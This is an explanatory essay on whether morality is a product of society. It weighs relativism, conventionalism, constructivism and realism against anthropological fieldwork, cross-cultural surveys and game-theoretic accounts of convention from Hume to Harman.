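# Is Morality a Product of Society? Relativism, Conventionalism, Constructivism and Realism, and the Evidence from Child Development

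## What does it mean to say that moral reasoning is socially conditioned?

To say that moral reasoning is socially conditioned is to say that people's judgments of right and wrong depend on the society they live in. Anthropologists study this idea by recording how moral codes differ from place to place, and developmental psychologists by examining how children come to judge that an act is wrong. Philosophers treat it as part of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Some people conclude from the evidence that morality is only a set of conventions. Others reply that a whole society can be wrong about slavery, much as it can be wrong about the age of the earth.

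Part of this dispute is verbal, because people use "socially conditioned" to mean several different things. A rule about food helps to separate them. In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues published a study in which they asked people in Bhubaneswar, an Indian temple town, and in Chicago to judge a series of short cases, including one about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The informants ranged from children of five to adults, and those in India came from both Brahman and "Untouchable" families, as Shweder (2012) reports in *Culture and moral development*. The Indians judged the widow's conduct a serious wrong, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the Indians believed that "hot" foods such as fish arouse desire, that a widow who gives way to desire offends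 her dead husband's spirit, and that great suffering follows.

Someone who calls this rule socially conditioned may mean any of four things:

- Origin: people in Bhubaneswar acquired the rule from their parents and others around them.
- Variation: other societies have no such rule.
- Constitution: the community's having adopted the rule is all that makes it binding.
- Function: the rule's only job is to mark which choices the community accepts.

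Fieldwork and experiments bear directly on where moral beliefs come from and how they vary between societies, but not on whether society makes acts right or wrong. An observer could know everything about how families in Bhubaneswar teach and enforce the rule against widows eating fish, and still not know whether a widow there does wrong by eating it.

### How the four claims come apart

The claim that moral reasoning has social origins is the easiest to grant. The psychologist Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, calls it uncontroversial that people develop in cultures and that cultural arrangements frame their moral lives. She disputes the further idea that people are copies of their culture, since even children reflect on its practices and sometimes reject them. But even if she is wrong and people adopt every moral rule ready-made from their culture, it would not follow that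 society constitutes morality.

C. S. Lewis (1952) argued in *Mere Christianity* that learning something from parents and teachers does not make it a human invention. He was answering people who had written to ask whether the moral law was just a convention that education puts into us. Children get the multiplication table from their teachers, and someone raised without any company would never pick it up, but nobody infers that people invented it and could have chosen a different one. We also learn to keep to the left of the road, where the rule might just as well have been to keep to the right. Both are taught, but only the road rule depends on agreement for its correctness. Lewis thought that morality belonged with mathematics, but he did not claim that the comparison proved this, and he offered separate arguments for it.

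The road rule also shows that when a society adopts a rule, the rule can bind someone who never learned it. A visitor to Britain who drives on the right without having heard the rule is still on the wrong side.

Variation between societies is also a poor guide to whether society constitutes morality. Societies have disagreed about the shape of the earth, but its shape did not depend on what they believed. If every country in the world drove on the left, the rule would still be a convention. A social origin need not produce variation either. Perhaps every society teaches its members to look after the young, since one that failed to do so would not last. Societies may also have different rules but agree on the underlying principles. Shweder's American informants would presumably also think it wrong for a widow to eat fish if they believed that this could bring great suffering on her dead husband's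 spirit.

Even if morality turned out to be innate, we would still have to ask whether it was accurate. Some philosophers argue that evolution gave human beings moral thought because it promotes cooperation and social cohesion, not because it tracks moral facts. If they are right, people everywhere could be born disposed to condemn betrayal, for example, even if there were no moral fact that betrayal is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) presents this argument along with the realist reply that evolution presumably also shaped the general abilities people use in physics and mathematics, and those abilities yield justified beliefs. So an innate moral sense, like a learned rule, might or might not be accurate.

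Function is the hardest of the four to define, because the claim depends so much on the word "only". A hospital's rule that surgeons wash their hands separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and the managers may want it for just that purpose, but it is a good rule because of bacteria. With the road rule, by contrast, agreement does make the rule binding, but its purpose is to prevent collisions, and marking out bad drivers is a means to that. Someone might make the stronger claim that the sentence "a widow must not eat fish" only announces what the community accepts. If so, the sentence could not report any further moral fact. But this is a claim about meaning, so it needs support from how people use moral language, and an account of what the rule does for the community does not provide that support.

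Defining morality by its function has a second problem. The psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt both describe morality as something that makes cooperation possible among people who would otherwise be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* includes the objections that many clearly nonmoral judgments also help societies flourish and that some actual moralities are dysfunctional. Marking choices as acceptable distinguishes morality even less, since dress codes and criminal law do that too.

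### Where the main positions stand

The philosophical positions differ mostly over what constitutes wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond, that it consists of carbon and that it is worth $1000. If everyone believed that it was not carbon, everyone would be wrong. But if everyone thought that it was worth more than $1000, it would be worth more. The issue is whether wrongness is like the carbon or like the price. We can put this question to each position by supposing that everybody in Bhubaneswar gave up the rule about fish tomorrow.

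Social conventionalists think wrongness is like the price. They hold that moral requirements are only rules that a society has adopted and enforces, and that it could have set differently. In the strict sense, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969, a convention is a regular way of acting that people follow because others do, when another way would have served as well. On the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's reading, the sociologist Émile Durkheim held a similar view, that whatever people agree on is moral. If Bhubaneswar dropped its rule against widows eating fish, conventionalists would say that a widow who then ate fish did nothing wrong, although her mother did wrong by eating it while the rule was in force.

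Metaethical relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of a person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of "polygamy is morally wrong", which may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but not true or false absolutely. Relativists would say that the widow's meal is wrong by the old standards of Bhubaneswar and innocent by the new ones, and that there is no further question of which standards are right. Relativism is close to conventionalism, but a group's standards need not be conventions. The contemporary relativist Jesse Prinz, for example, ties the truth of a moral judgment to the sentiments of the person who makes it, and people do not adopt sentiments the way they adopt traffic rules.

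Strictly speaking, relativism is compatible with realism. Someone might believe that different castes have different duties simply because the universe is that way. On this view, moral truth varies from group to group but doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Relativists usually mean, however, that a group's own traditions, convictions or practices determine what is morally true for that group, which is a version of the constitution claim.

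Metaethical constructivists hold that moral truths are fixed by what a suitable procedure of choice or reasoning would produce. The term entered moral theory with lectures that John Rawls published in 1980, and he meant it to name an alternative to both realism and scepticism. Moral truth, on this view, depends on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, whatever a society has in fact agreed to. A change of mind in Bhubaneswar would therefore not change the moral truth by itself. Constructivists would ask whether people reasoning properly, widows included, could accept the rule. *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that moral questions have answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". On the opposing view, which she calls "substantive realism",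 the procedures are correct because they track moral facts that exist independently of them.

Moral realists, finally, hold that some moral claims are true and that their truth is stance-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what any person or society thinks or feels about them. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, explains roughly that a fact is stance-independent if a full account of what it consists in mentions no one's attitudes, actual or counterfactual. The word "counterfactual" excludes constructivism, which bases moral truths on agreements that people *would* make. Realists can still accept that morality has to do with minds. Another of Shweder's cases was a man who kicks a sleeping dog, and a realist can say that the kick is wrong because it causes pain, which is a mental state but not an opinion about whether the kick is wrong.

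Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely, for the view that moral claims try to state facts and that some of them succeed. A constructivist could accept that view, so the strict definition needs the clause about independence. Strict realism also does not imply that anyone has the moral facts right. If the facts do not depend on our opinions, all of us may be mistaken about them, and a realist could think that people in Bhubaneswar are wrong about widows, or that people in Chicago are.

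Two further positions reject the shared assumption that some moral claims are true. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are never true, because nothing has a property such as wrongness. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval rather than report facts.

### Two ambiguous words

The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral", one opposed to "immoral" and the other to "non-moral". When Shweder's informants condemned the widow, we can ask whether their judgment was a moral one or a judgment of etiquette, prudence or religious law, and we can also ask whether it was correct. Showing that a judgment is moral in kind does not show that it is correct, yet writers confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the moral/conventional distinction criticizes the psychologist Larry Nucci for presenting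 evidence that a judgment is moral in kind and then writing as though he had shown it to be true.

The noun "morality" is ambiguous in the same way. In a descriptive sense, it refers to a code that some group or person actually endorses, as in "the morality of the Greeks". In a normative sense, it refers to the code that all rational people would endorse under suitable conditions. Similarly, "food" can mean what people regard as food, or what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. In the descriptive sense, it is close to a truism that a society's morality is a product of that society, and realists can accept it. The dispute is about the normative sense. Relativists such as Prinz and Gilbert Harman say that no such code exists, and that the only moralities are those that societies and individuals actually have.

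"Constructivism" is also a confusing term, because psychologists and philosophers use it for largely unrelated theories. Developmental constructivism is the theory that children build moral concepts by reflecting on their own experience. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg held it, and so does Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel, who tested whether young children treat moral rules as conventions. Its rivals are nativism, the view that important parts of moral thinking are innate, and social learning theories, which hold that children acquire rules from parents, peers and other people. These theories all address the question of origin, whereas metaethical constructivism addresses the question of constitution and has realism and relativism as its rivals.

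A person can therefore hold either kind of constructivism without the other. A developmental constructivist may be a realist who thinks that children work out the wrongness of hitting much as they work out that two and two make four. A follower of Rawls may think that children get all their morals from their parents, and that the procedure comes in only when adults ask which of those morals are justified. O'Neill (1998) notes in *Constructivism in ethics* that some sociologists also use "constructivism" for the view that ethics is artificial, built out of social norms or attitudes. This is closer to a view that Rawls's followers reject than to their own.

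### A short history

These claims are much older than the modern distinctions between them. Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BCE, connected the claims about origin and variation in a story retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much money would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did, and then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn theirs, as the Greeks did. Each side was horrified, and Herodotus concluded with the poet Pindar that custom is lord of all. His contemporary Protagoras went further and made a claim about constitution. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), he holds that the just and the unjust are for each state whatever it thinks and enacts, though he allows that a state can be mistaken about what is to its advantage. Relativism then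 lay mostly dormant until modern times. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that no statement of fact entails a conclusion about how to act, and that morality rests on feeling more than on reason. He was not a relativist, but relativists found both arguments useful. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner stated the constitution claim outright in *Folkways* (1906), arguing that for the members of a society "right" can only mean conformity to its mores, and that there is no higher tribunal to judge between different societies' mores. Franz Boas, the most influential anthropologist of the period, proposed a more modest rule of method, that scientists should study each society on its own terms and pass no moral verdict. Several of his students, among them Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits, turned this method into a view about ethics, and in 1947 the American Anthropological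 Association submitted a similar view to the United Nations, which was then debating a declaration of universal human rights.

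## How much do moral codes differ between societies?

By 1947 many anthropologists thought fieldwork had shown that moral codes differ a great deal between societies. Philosophers now call this view descriptive relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the empirical claim that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and that their disagreements matter much more than whatever they agree on. Societies clearly disagree about some things, but the last part of the definition is harder to establish because it requires weighing disagreements against agreements. A researcher who listed fifty different marriage customs would still have to decide how much they weigh against, say, a shared belief that parents must feed their children.

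### The anthropologists' case

Sumner, in *Folkways*, explained moral codes as habits that began as practical solutions to shared needs. People who live together try out ways of getting food, winning a spouse or appeasing ghosts. Some of these ways catch on, and later generations follow them because their ancestors did. Sumner called the habits "mores" once people came to believe that they protect the group's welfare. Much of the book catalogues customs such as cannibalism, blood revenge and child sacrifice, and one chapter is titled "The mores can make anything right and prevent condemnation of anything".

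Benedict (1934) reached a similar view in *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, where she drew on psychiatry to argue that even the line between normal and abnormal people depends on culture. Among the Shasta of California, women who fell into rigid trances became healers of great prestige. On Dobu, an island in Melanesia, people took a good yam crop as proof that its owner had used magic to steal from the neighbours' gardens, and no woman left her cooking pot untended for fear of poison. One man there was cheerful and liked to help others, and everybody thought he was crazy. The Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, considered it noble for a chief whose son had died to go visiting, tell his host "My prince has died today, and you go with him", and kill him.

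Benedict compared cultures to languages. Each language uses only a few of the sounds the human voice can make. Each society likewise selects a few of the possible ways of behaving, honours the people who take to them easily and treats the others as deviants. She concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". This claim about what morality is goes well beyond the variety she had described. She was more careful about how much moral codes vary, and thought it quite possible that researchers would find a few ideas of right and wrong that all humans share.

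Melville Herskovits drafted the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which makes three claims. The first is that individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. The second is that science has found no technique for ranking cultures by quality. The third is that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's code would apply less well to mankind as a whole. Herskovits was also writing against colonialism, and he blamed the idea of the "white man's burden" for the exploitation of millions of people. Only the third claim depends on how much moral codes differ, and Herskovits himself complained that Western thinkers had overlooked a "hard core of similarities between cultures".

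The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. According to its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, although it came to represent something like an official view. In 1999 a majority of members voted for a declaration that commits the association to oppose abuses, starting from the "base line" of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

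### Different values or different facts?

The evidence in these works consists largely of practices, and two societies with the same values can have different practices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker discussed. An Eskimo man kills his aged father, and his neighbours approve because this spares the old man suffering. In most other societies, people would call it murder.

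If one society accepts the killing of aged parents and another condemns it, the two may value different things. Perhaps only one of them thinks that children must protect their parents' lives to the end. But both may think children should spare their parents suffering, and differ only about what this requires. An old man who can no longer keep up with a hunting party in the Arctic might face a slow death, while an old man in a town would be looked after for some years. Duncker favoured the second explanation. He argued that killing a parent to spare him suffering is not the same act as the killing that other societies condemn, so we should not infer that their values conflict.

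We could test these readings by changing the circumstances. If the values are the same, a son who moved from the Arctic to a town with a hospital should stop thinking he ought to kill his father, and a townsman stranded on the ice with his father should start to understand the reason for doing so. If the townsman still refused, knowing exactly what his father faced, some difference in values would remain. This seems quite likely in at least some cases, since people in rich countries who agree about how much a dying patient is suffering still disagree about euthanasia.

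Differences in factual belief can have the same effect, as with the rule about widows and fish in Bhubaneswar. Sumner himself collected many customs that began with a false inference. After a Portuguese man died in Molembo, a pestilence broke out, and from then on the people there did everything they could to stop any white man from dying in their country. Anyone who thought such deaths caused epidemics would want to do the same. The Dobuans' suspicion also looks less strange if we assume that neighbours really can steal yams by magic.

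The Kwakiutl chief is harder to explain in this way. Benedict reported that the killers did not try to connect the victim with the death they were mourning. They took the death as an insult, and the chief answered it by killing someone. They may have held some further belief, perhaps about what a dead prince needs, that would make the killing intelligible to outsiders. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, critics of descriptive relativism have to show that such a belief is the best explanation of a disagreement, not just a possible one.

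### Brandt among the Hopi

The philosopher Richard Brandt saw that ordinary ethnographies would not settle the matter. He warned against relying on "bare information about intercultural differences in ethical opinion or attitude" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*). He thought researchers also had to find out whether people who disagreed had the same factual beliefs, so he did his own fieldwork with the Hopi in the American Southwest and published it in 1954.

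The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes Brandt's best-known case. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived long. "Nobody objects to this", one informant told him. Brandt supposed that many white Americans would object, and he looked for a factual belief that might explain the difference. The Hopi he spoke to did not think animals were unable to feel pain, or that animals were rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

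Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, objects that practices and utterances get their meaning from their cultural setting, so we cannot be sure that a Hopi and an outsider who seem to disagree about the birds are talking about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can give us reasonable confidence. If they could not, nobody could use fieldwork to show that societies agree either. This reply seems right, but Brandt's finding is rather narrow. He failed to find a relevant belief, which does not show that there was none. The Hopi and the white Americans may also have agreed that pain is bad but disagreed about how much a bird's pain counts.

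Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen looked for similar disagreements within the United States by sending employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from the South were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than those from the North, but replies about the thief did not differ significantly. Nisbett and Cohen attributed this to a "culture of honor", in which a man must answer insults or look weak. Employers in both regions were given the same facts, so it is hard to see how factual beliefs could explain the gap. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser respond that Northerners and Southerners may both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly.

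Fraser and Hauser prefer a result from Linda Abarbanell and Hauser's study of Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico. Rural Mayans judged that harming someone was no worse than letting the same harm happen, while Mayans in a nearby city judged it substantially worse, as did Western internet users. This difference within one people concerns a principle, and different opinions about the facts of a case do not obviously explain it.

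### Surveys of many societies

Brandt's method can show that a deep disagreement exists, but not how common such disagreements are. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse took up the broader question in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. They used ethnographies of sixty societies from an archive called the Human Relations Area Files. Coders read passages about ethics and recorded whether each treated one of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

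Curry and his colleagues found 962 such evaluations, and 961 of them were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign that others did not intimidate the thief. They found most of the seven values in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the mores can make anything right, at least for whole categories of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that moral codes are alike. The coders looked only for the theory's seven behaviours, so they could not tell how much of a society's morality concerns other things, such as what a widow may eat. Their categories were also broad. A society that thinks helping kin means sending money to cousins and one that thinks it means avenging a murdered brother would both count as valuing it.

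Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey in *Moral Universals* (2024) to the remaining societies in the archive, bringing the total to 256. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values, used software to count those words in ethnographic accounts of morality, and checked the results against the earlier hand coding. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. But a word count can identify passages about bravery without identifying what a brave person is supposed to do. Since both studies used the same archive, they also share any bias among the ethnographers who wrote it.

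Assigning one moral code to each society may also overlook disagreement within it. These debates have rarely quoted dissenters, such as the kindly man on Dobu. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics accuse anthropologists of picturing cultures as separate and uniform, when cultures really overlap and change, and their members disagree. This makes it harder to know what a society's values are, but it does not show that there is less moral disagreement, and there might be more, within societies as well as between them.

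Two other projects asked people directly instead of relying on ethnographers' summaries. In a 2016 study, Clark Barrett and colleagues told short stories about wrongdoing to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, to find out how much it mattered whether the wrongdoer had acted on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intentions made a major difference in some of the societies, including both Western ones, and little or no difference in others. If so, even the idea that accidental harm is much less bad than deliberate harm is stronger in some societies than in others. Dan Sperber, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, judged that the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. One possible problem with such stories is that a person who says a careless neighbour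 deserves punishment may mean that somebody has to make up for the loss, not that the neighbour is as wicked as a thief.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected answers to three dilemmas from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In each dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it kills one person instead. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to divert the trolley with a switch, to divert it onto a loop where the one person's body would stop it, or to push a man off a footbridge into its path. In every country, people found the switch most acceptable and the push least acceptable. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied widely between countries and was lower where it is harder to leave existing relationships and form new ones. The participants volunteered on a website, so the study probably missed most people like those Barrett's team interviewed. It also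 recorded their choices but not their reasons, and the same ranking could come from different moral ideas.

### Could societies disagree about everything?

Some philosophers think that we can rule out descriptive relativism without any fieldwork. Donald Davidson argued that we cannot translate another society's language unless we assume that its speakers agree with us about most things. If we translate one of their words as "tree" and nearly everything they say about "trees" turns out to be false, we should eventually conclude that the word does not mean "tree". Davidson thought the same was true of moral words. If we translated a word as "wrong", and its speakers applied it to generosity but never to betrayal, we would probably have mistranslated it. On this view, any moral disagreement presupposes even more agreement, so descriptive relativism cannot be true.

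Critics reply that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". People's reactions to jokes vary widely, and when foreigners laugh at things we don't find funny, we don't conclude that we have mistranslated their word for "amusing". Davidson believed that his argument covered evaluations too. But even if it does, it might guarantee agreement only on very basic ones, leaving a lot of room for disagreement about the rest.

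Philippa Foot made a related argument about particular virtues, that not just anything could count as courage, any more than just anything could count as rude. Defenders of descriptive relativism can respond in two ways, depending on how we define courage. If it means facing difficulty for the sake of some perceived good, nearly everyone values it, but warriors and pacifists will call different acts courageous. If it means a warrior's readiness to face death in battle, warriors and pacifists will agree about which acts are courageous, but pacifists will deny that we should value them.

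I think these arguments refute the most extreme view, that another society's morality might have nothing in common with ours. But they do not apply to cases like Brandt's, in which people who understand each other well and agree about a great deal disagree about something important.

### What societies share and where they differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry last revised in June 2026, reports that the view that societies substantially agree about morality has gained support in recent years. Many otherwise different societies prohibit lying, stealing, adultery and killing, and versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in some traditional Buddhist texts.

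However, societies that prohibit killing can differ on whom the prohibition protects. Sumner described groups that kept peace among themselves but thought it a virtue to plunder and enslave outsiders. Herskovits observed in the American Anthropological Association statement that slave owners wrote the American Declaration of Independence. These people had ideas of peace and liberty but applied them to fewer people than their critics do. The Hopi and white Americans may have differed in a similar way over how far their moral rules applied to birds.

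Societies also rank shared values differently. The philosopher David Wong contrasts moralities centred on relationships, which emphasize family and community, with moralities centred on rights, which emphasize individual freedom. People on each side can often see the other's position as reasonable because they care about both kinds of good, but they may still give opposite advice to a woman whose parents have chosen a husband for her.

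## Could morality be a set of social conventions?

Conventionalists can accept both the similarities and the differences that fieldworkers have found between moral codes. People everywhere want the same food, land and partners as others around them, so every society probably needs some rule about theft, but the details can differ between societies. Conventionalists add that such a rule binds people only because their society has settled on it. David Hume gave the first detailed argument of this kind, though he applied it to property rather than to all of morality.

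### Hume's rowers

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of the *Treatise* (1739–40), Hume observed that possessions, unlike the satisfactions of the mind or the use of one's limbs, can be taken and enjoyed by someone else. A thief can enjoy a stolen sack of grain as much as its holder would have, and there is never enough grain for everyone. People also care more about themselves, their relatives and their friends than about strangers. Hume thought that property would be pointless if goods were plentiful or if people cared about everyone as much as they care about themselves. Nobody owns the air, because there is plenty of it, and close friends often stop distinguishing between "mine" and "thine".

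Ordinarily, each person does better if everybody leaves other people's possessions alone than if nobody does. Everyone sees this, knows that the others see it too, and holds back as long as they do. Hume called the result a convention. He compared it to two men rowing a boat together without having promised each other anything, and he thought languages and money arose in the same way. The rule grew slowly as people found out what happened when they broke it. He argued that people could have ideas of justice, property or obligation only once the convention existed. Before then, a man could hold a sack of grain but could not own it, so taking it from him would not have been theft.

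This is a claim about constitution as well as origin, but a limited one. Hume thought that people had some moral ideas before any convention. For example, they would blame a man who neglected his family for the sake of a stranger, because people normally care more about their families. He also thought that people established the rules of justice out of self-interest, but that we consider it virtuous to keep them because we sympathize with the public good they serve. Sympathy, in his view, is part of human nature.

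### Driving and stealing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), philosophers then largely neglected the topic until David Lewis took it up in 1969. Lewis used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. His account is arguably still the standard view among philosophers, although *Convention for One Thought* (2026) extends it to conventions that a person keeps with her own past and future selves.

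On Lewis's definition, a regular way of acting is a convention in a group if nearly everyone follows it, nearly everyone expects the others to follow it, and nearly everyone prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that they would prefer to follow if the others followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

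Suppose Ann and Bob are driving towards each other on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, which is worth 1 to each. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they block each other, which is worth 0 to each. Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Bob's are the same with the names exchanged.

| Ann's choice | If Bob keeps left | If Bob keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 |
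| Keep right | 0 | 1 |

If both drivers keep left, neither gains by switching alone, so the solution is stable. The same is true if both keep right, and the payoffs favour neither side. If Ann thinks that Bob will keep left with probability *p*, then keeping left is worth *p* to her on average and keeping right is worth 1 − *p*, so she should keep left whenever *p* is more than one half. Her choice depends only on what she expects Bob to do, and her best evidence is what drivers have done before. Once drivers in a country habitually keep left, hardly anyone has a reason to stop.

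Stealing works differently. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours who grow yams, and each can steal from the other's garden at night. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both steal, they spoil part of the crop, and each gets 1. If only one steals, the thief gets 5 and the victim gets 0. The last row of the table gives Ann's payoffs if the other villagers take 3 from every thief.

| Ann's choice | If Bob holds back | If Bob steals |
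|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Steal | 5 | 1 |
| Steal, with a sanction of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without the sanction, Ann does better by stealing whether or not Bob steals. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he doesn't, and 1 instead of 0 if he does. The same is true for Bob, so both steal and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither stole. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Precedent alone will not solve it, because if Ann knows that Bob never steals, she gains even more by stealing from him. With the sanction, stealing gets her 2 instead of 3 if Bob doesn't steal, and −2 instead of 0 if he does, so she does better by not stealing in either case. Any sanction larger than 2 would have this effect.

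In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished conventions, which people follow because it suits them to do what others do, from enforced norms, which can make people do what they would otherwise prefer not to. Rules against theft, cheating and violence look more like enforced norms, because people are often tempted to break them.

Hume's rule about property falls in between. Neighbours meet every day, and if Ann steals on Monday, Bob can steal from Tuesday onwards. After three days she has 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, when she could have had 9. If each expects the other to react like this, each does best to hold back as long as the other does, much as the rowers keep time. But this works only if Bob finds out who robbed him. In a later work Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who keeps the rules in general but breaks them when nobody will notice. He admitted that it would be hard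 to find an argument to satisfy such a man if his heart did not rebel at doing this.

### Morality as a bargain

Gilbert Harman extended the conventionalist account from property to the rest of morality. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 article, Harman (2015) argued that morality comes from a tacit agreement among the members of a group. People agree, in his sense, if each intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. They need not have discussed it, and the intention may be little more than a habit.

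Harman applied this to what he called inner judgments, such as that somebody ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong of him to do it. He compared them to the judgment that a dog is large. A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not large for a dog, and there is no further question of whether it is simply large. He thought that an act is likewise wrong only in relation to some agreement, normally one shared by the speaker, the audience and the person being judged. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up to respect the "family" and despise everybody else, and whose next job is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. Harman thought that we would misuse the word "ought" if we said that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, because our reasons do not matter to him, although we can still call him a criminal and send the police after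 him.

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replied that telling a hired killer he ought not to kill would usually be pointless, since nobody expects to persuade him, but would still make sense. We might have good reason to say the same thing about him to a friend who believes that people must keep their promises and wonders whether this applies to a promise to commit murder.

Harman's most interesting evidence is that most people evidently regard the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. They think that a surgeon should save as many patients as possible, but must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others who need organs. This is puzzling if morality grew out of sympathy, since five deaths are worse than one. Harman explained it by supposing that morality is a compromise between people of unequal wealth and strength. Everyone benefits if people refrain from harming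 each other, so everyone could accept a strict rule against it. But a strict rule of mutual aid would mostly burden the rich and the strong, who would give a lot of help and need very little, so they would hold out for a weaker one.

Conventions can form without open negotiation. Harman (1983), in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, used the example of Hume's rowers. Each rower adjusts to the other until they pull at the same speed, usually somewhere between the speeds they would have chosen separately. He thought all of morality consists of conventions people reach in this way, through "continual tacit bargaining and adjustment".

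Lomasky doubted that the bargain would come out as Harman supposed. A strong but poor man has little to fear from a rich but weak one and could take his goods by force, so he would lose by agreeing not to harm him. The rich and strong would have no selfish reason to accept even a weak duty to help. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, added that rich and poor are about equally likely to need an organ. If so, self-interested bargainers might well allow the surgeon to operate, since someone equally likely to be any of the six patients would have a five in six chance of surviving under that rule and a one in six chance without it. Infants have nothing to bargain with, yet we count killing them as a serious harm.

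Harman could answer some of this, because he thought that moral principles were shaped not only by bargaining but also by people's efforts to make them coherent. He explained our concern for animals this way. Nobody makes agreements with animals, but it would be arbitrary to condemn cruelty to people and ignore cruelty to other creatures. A similar argument might cover infants. But the more we rely on coherence, the less bargaining explains. Lomasky explained the surgeon case differently, arguing that harming people interferes with their living their own lives, while merely failing to help them does not. If he is right, harming can be worse than not helping even without any bargain.

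### Patterns of approval

Other theorists have tried to explain how a group could come to share standards without bargaining. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers say "hello" when they answer the telephone because others have done so, though another word would do just as well. Leibo and colleagues point out that approval and disapproval can be conventional too, since we learn from others which acts to frown on, and even that frowning is the way to show disapproval. On their account, if people throughout a society, including strangers, reproduce the same pattern of approval and disapproval, the behaviour it encourages is a norm.

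On this account, disapproval can work even if it never reaches the offender. Anyone who hears the neighbours gossip about a coward learns what they think of cowardice. Leibo and colleagues describe a study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd of the Turkana, Kenyan herders who raid other groups for cattle and have no central authority to conscript fighters. Mathew and Boyd told people stories about a warrior who had let down his raiding party. Listeners were significantly more willing to endorse sanctions, such as criticizing him or refusing to lend him an animal, when he was a coward than when he was unskilled.

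Norms of this kind should be fairly stable, because everyone who disapproves adds to the precedent for disapproving. But bad norms can be stable for the same reason, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. If Ann and Bob's village took 3 from everyone who did *not* steal, both would steal and get 1 each instead of 3. Stealing would be appropriate in that village, in the sense that people there generally approved of it, but it would be right only if "right" means nothing more than "appropriate" in this sense.

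### Does morality have a job to do?

Some people think morality is a set of social conventions whose only function is to mark which choices a group accepts. This view is simple, but it does not explain why people care so much about which choices are acceptable, or why they argue about changing the rules. Several theories try to explain this by proposing that morality has another function.

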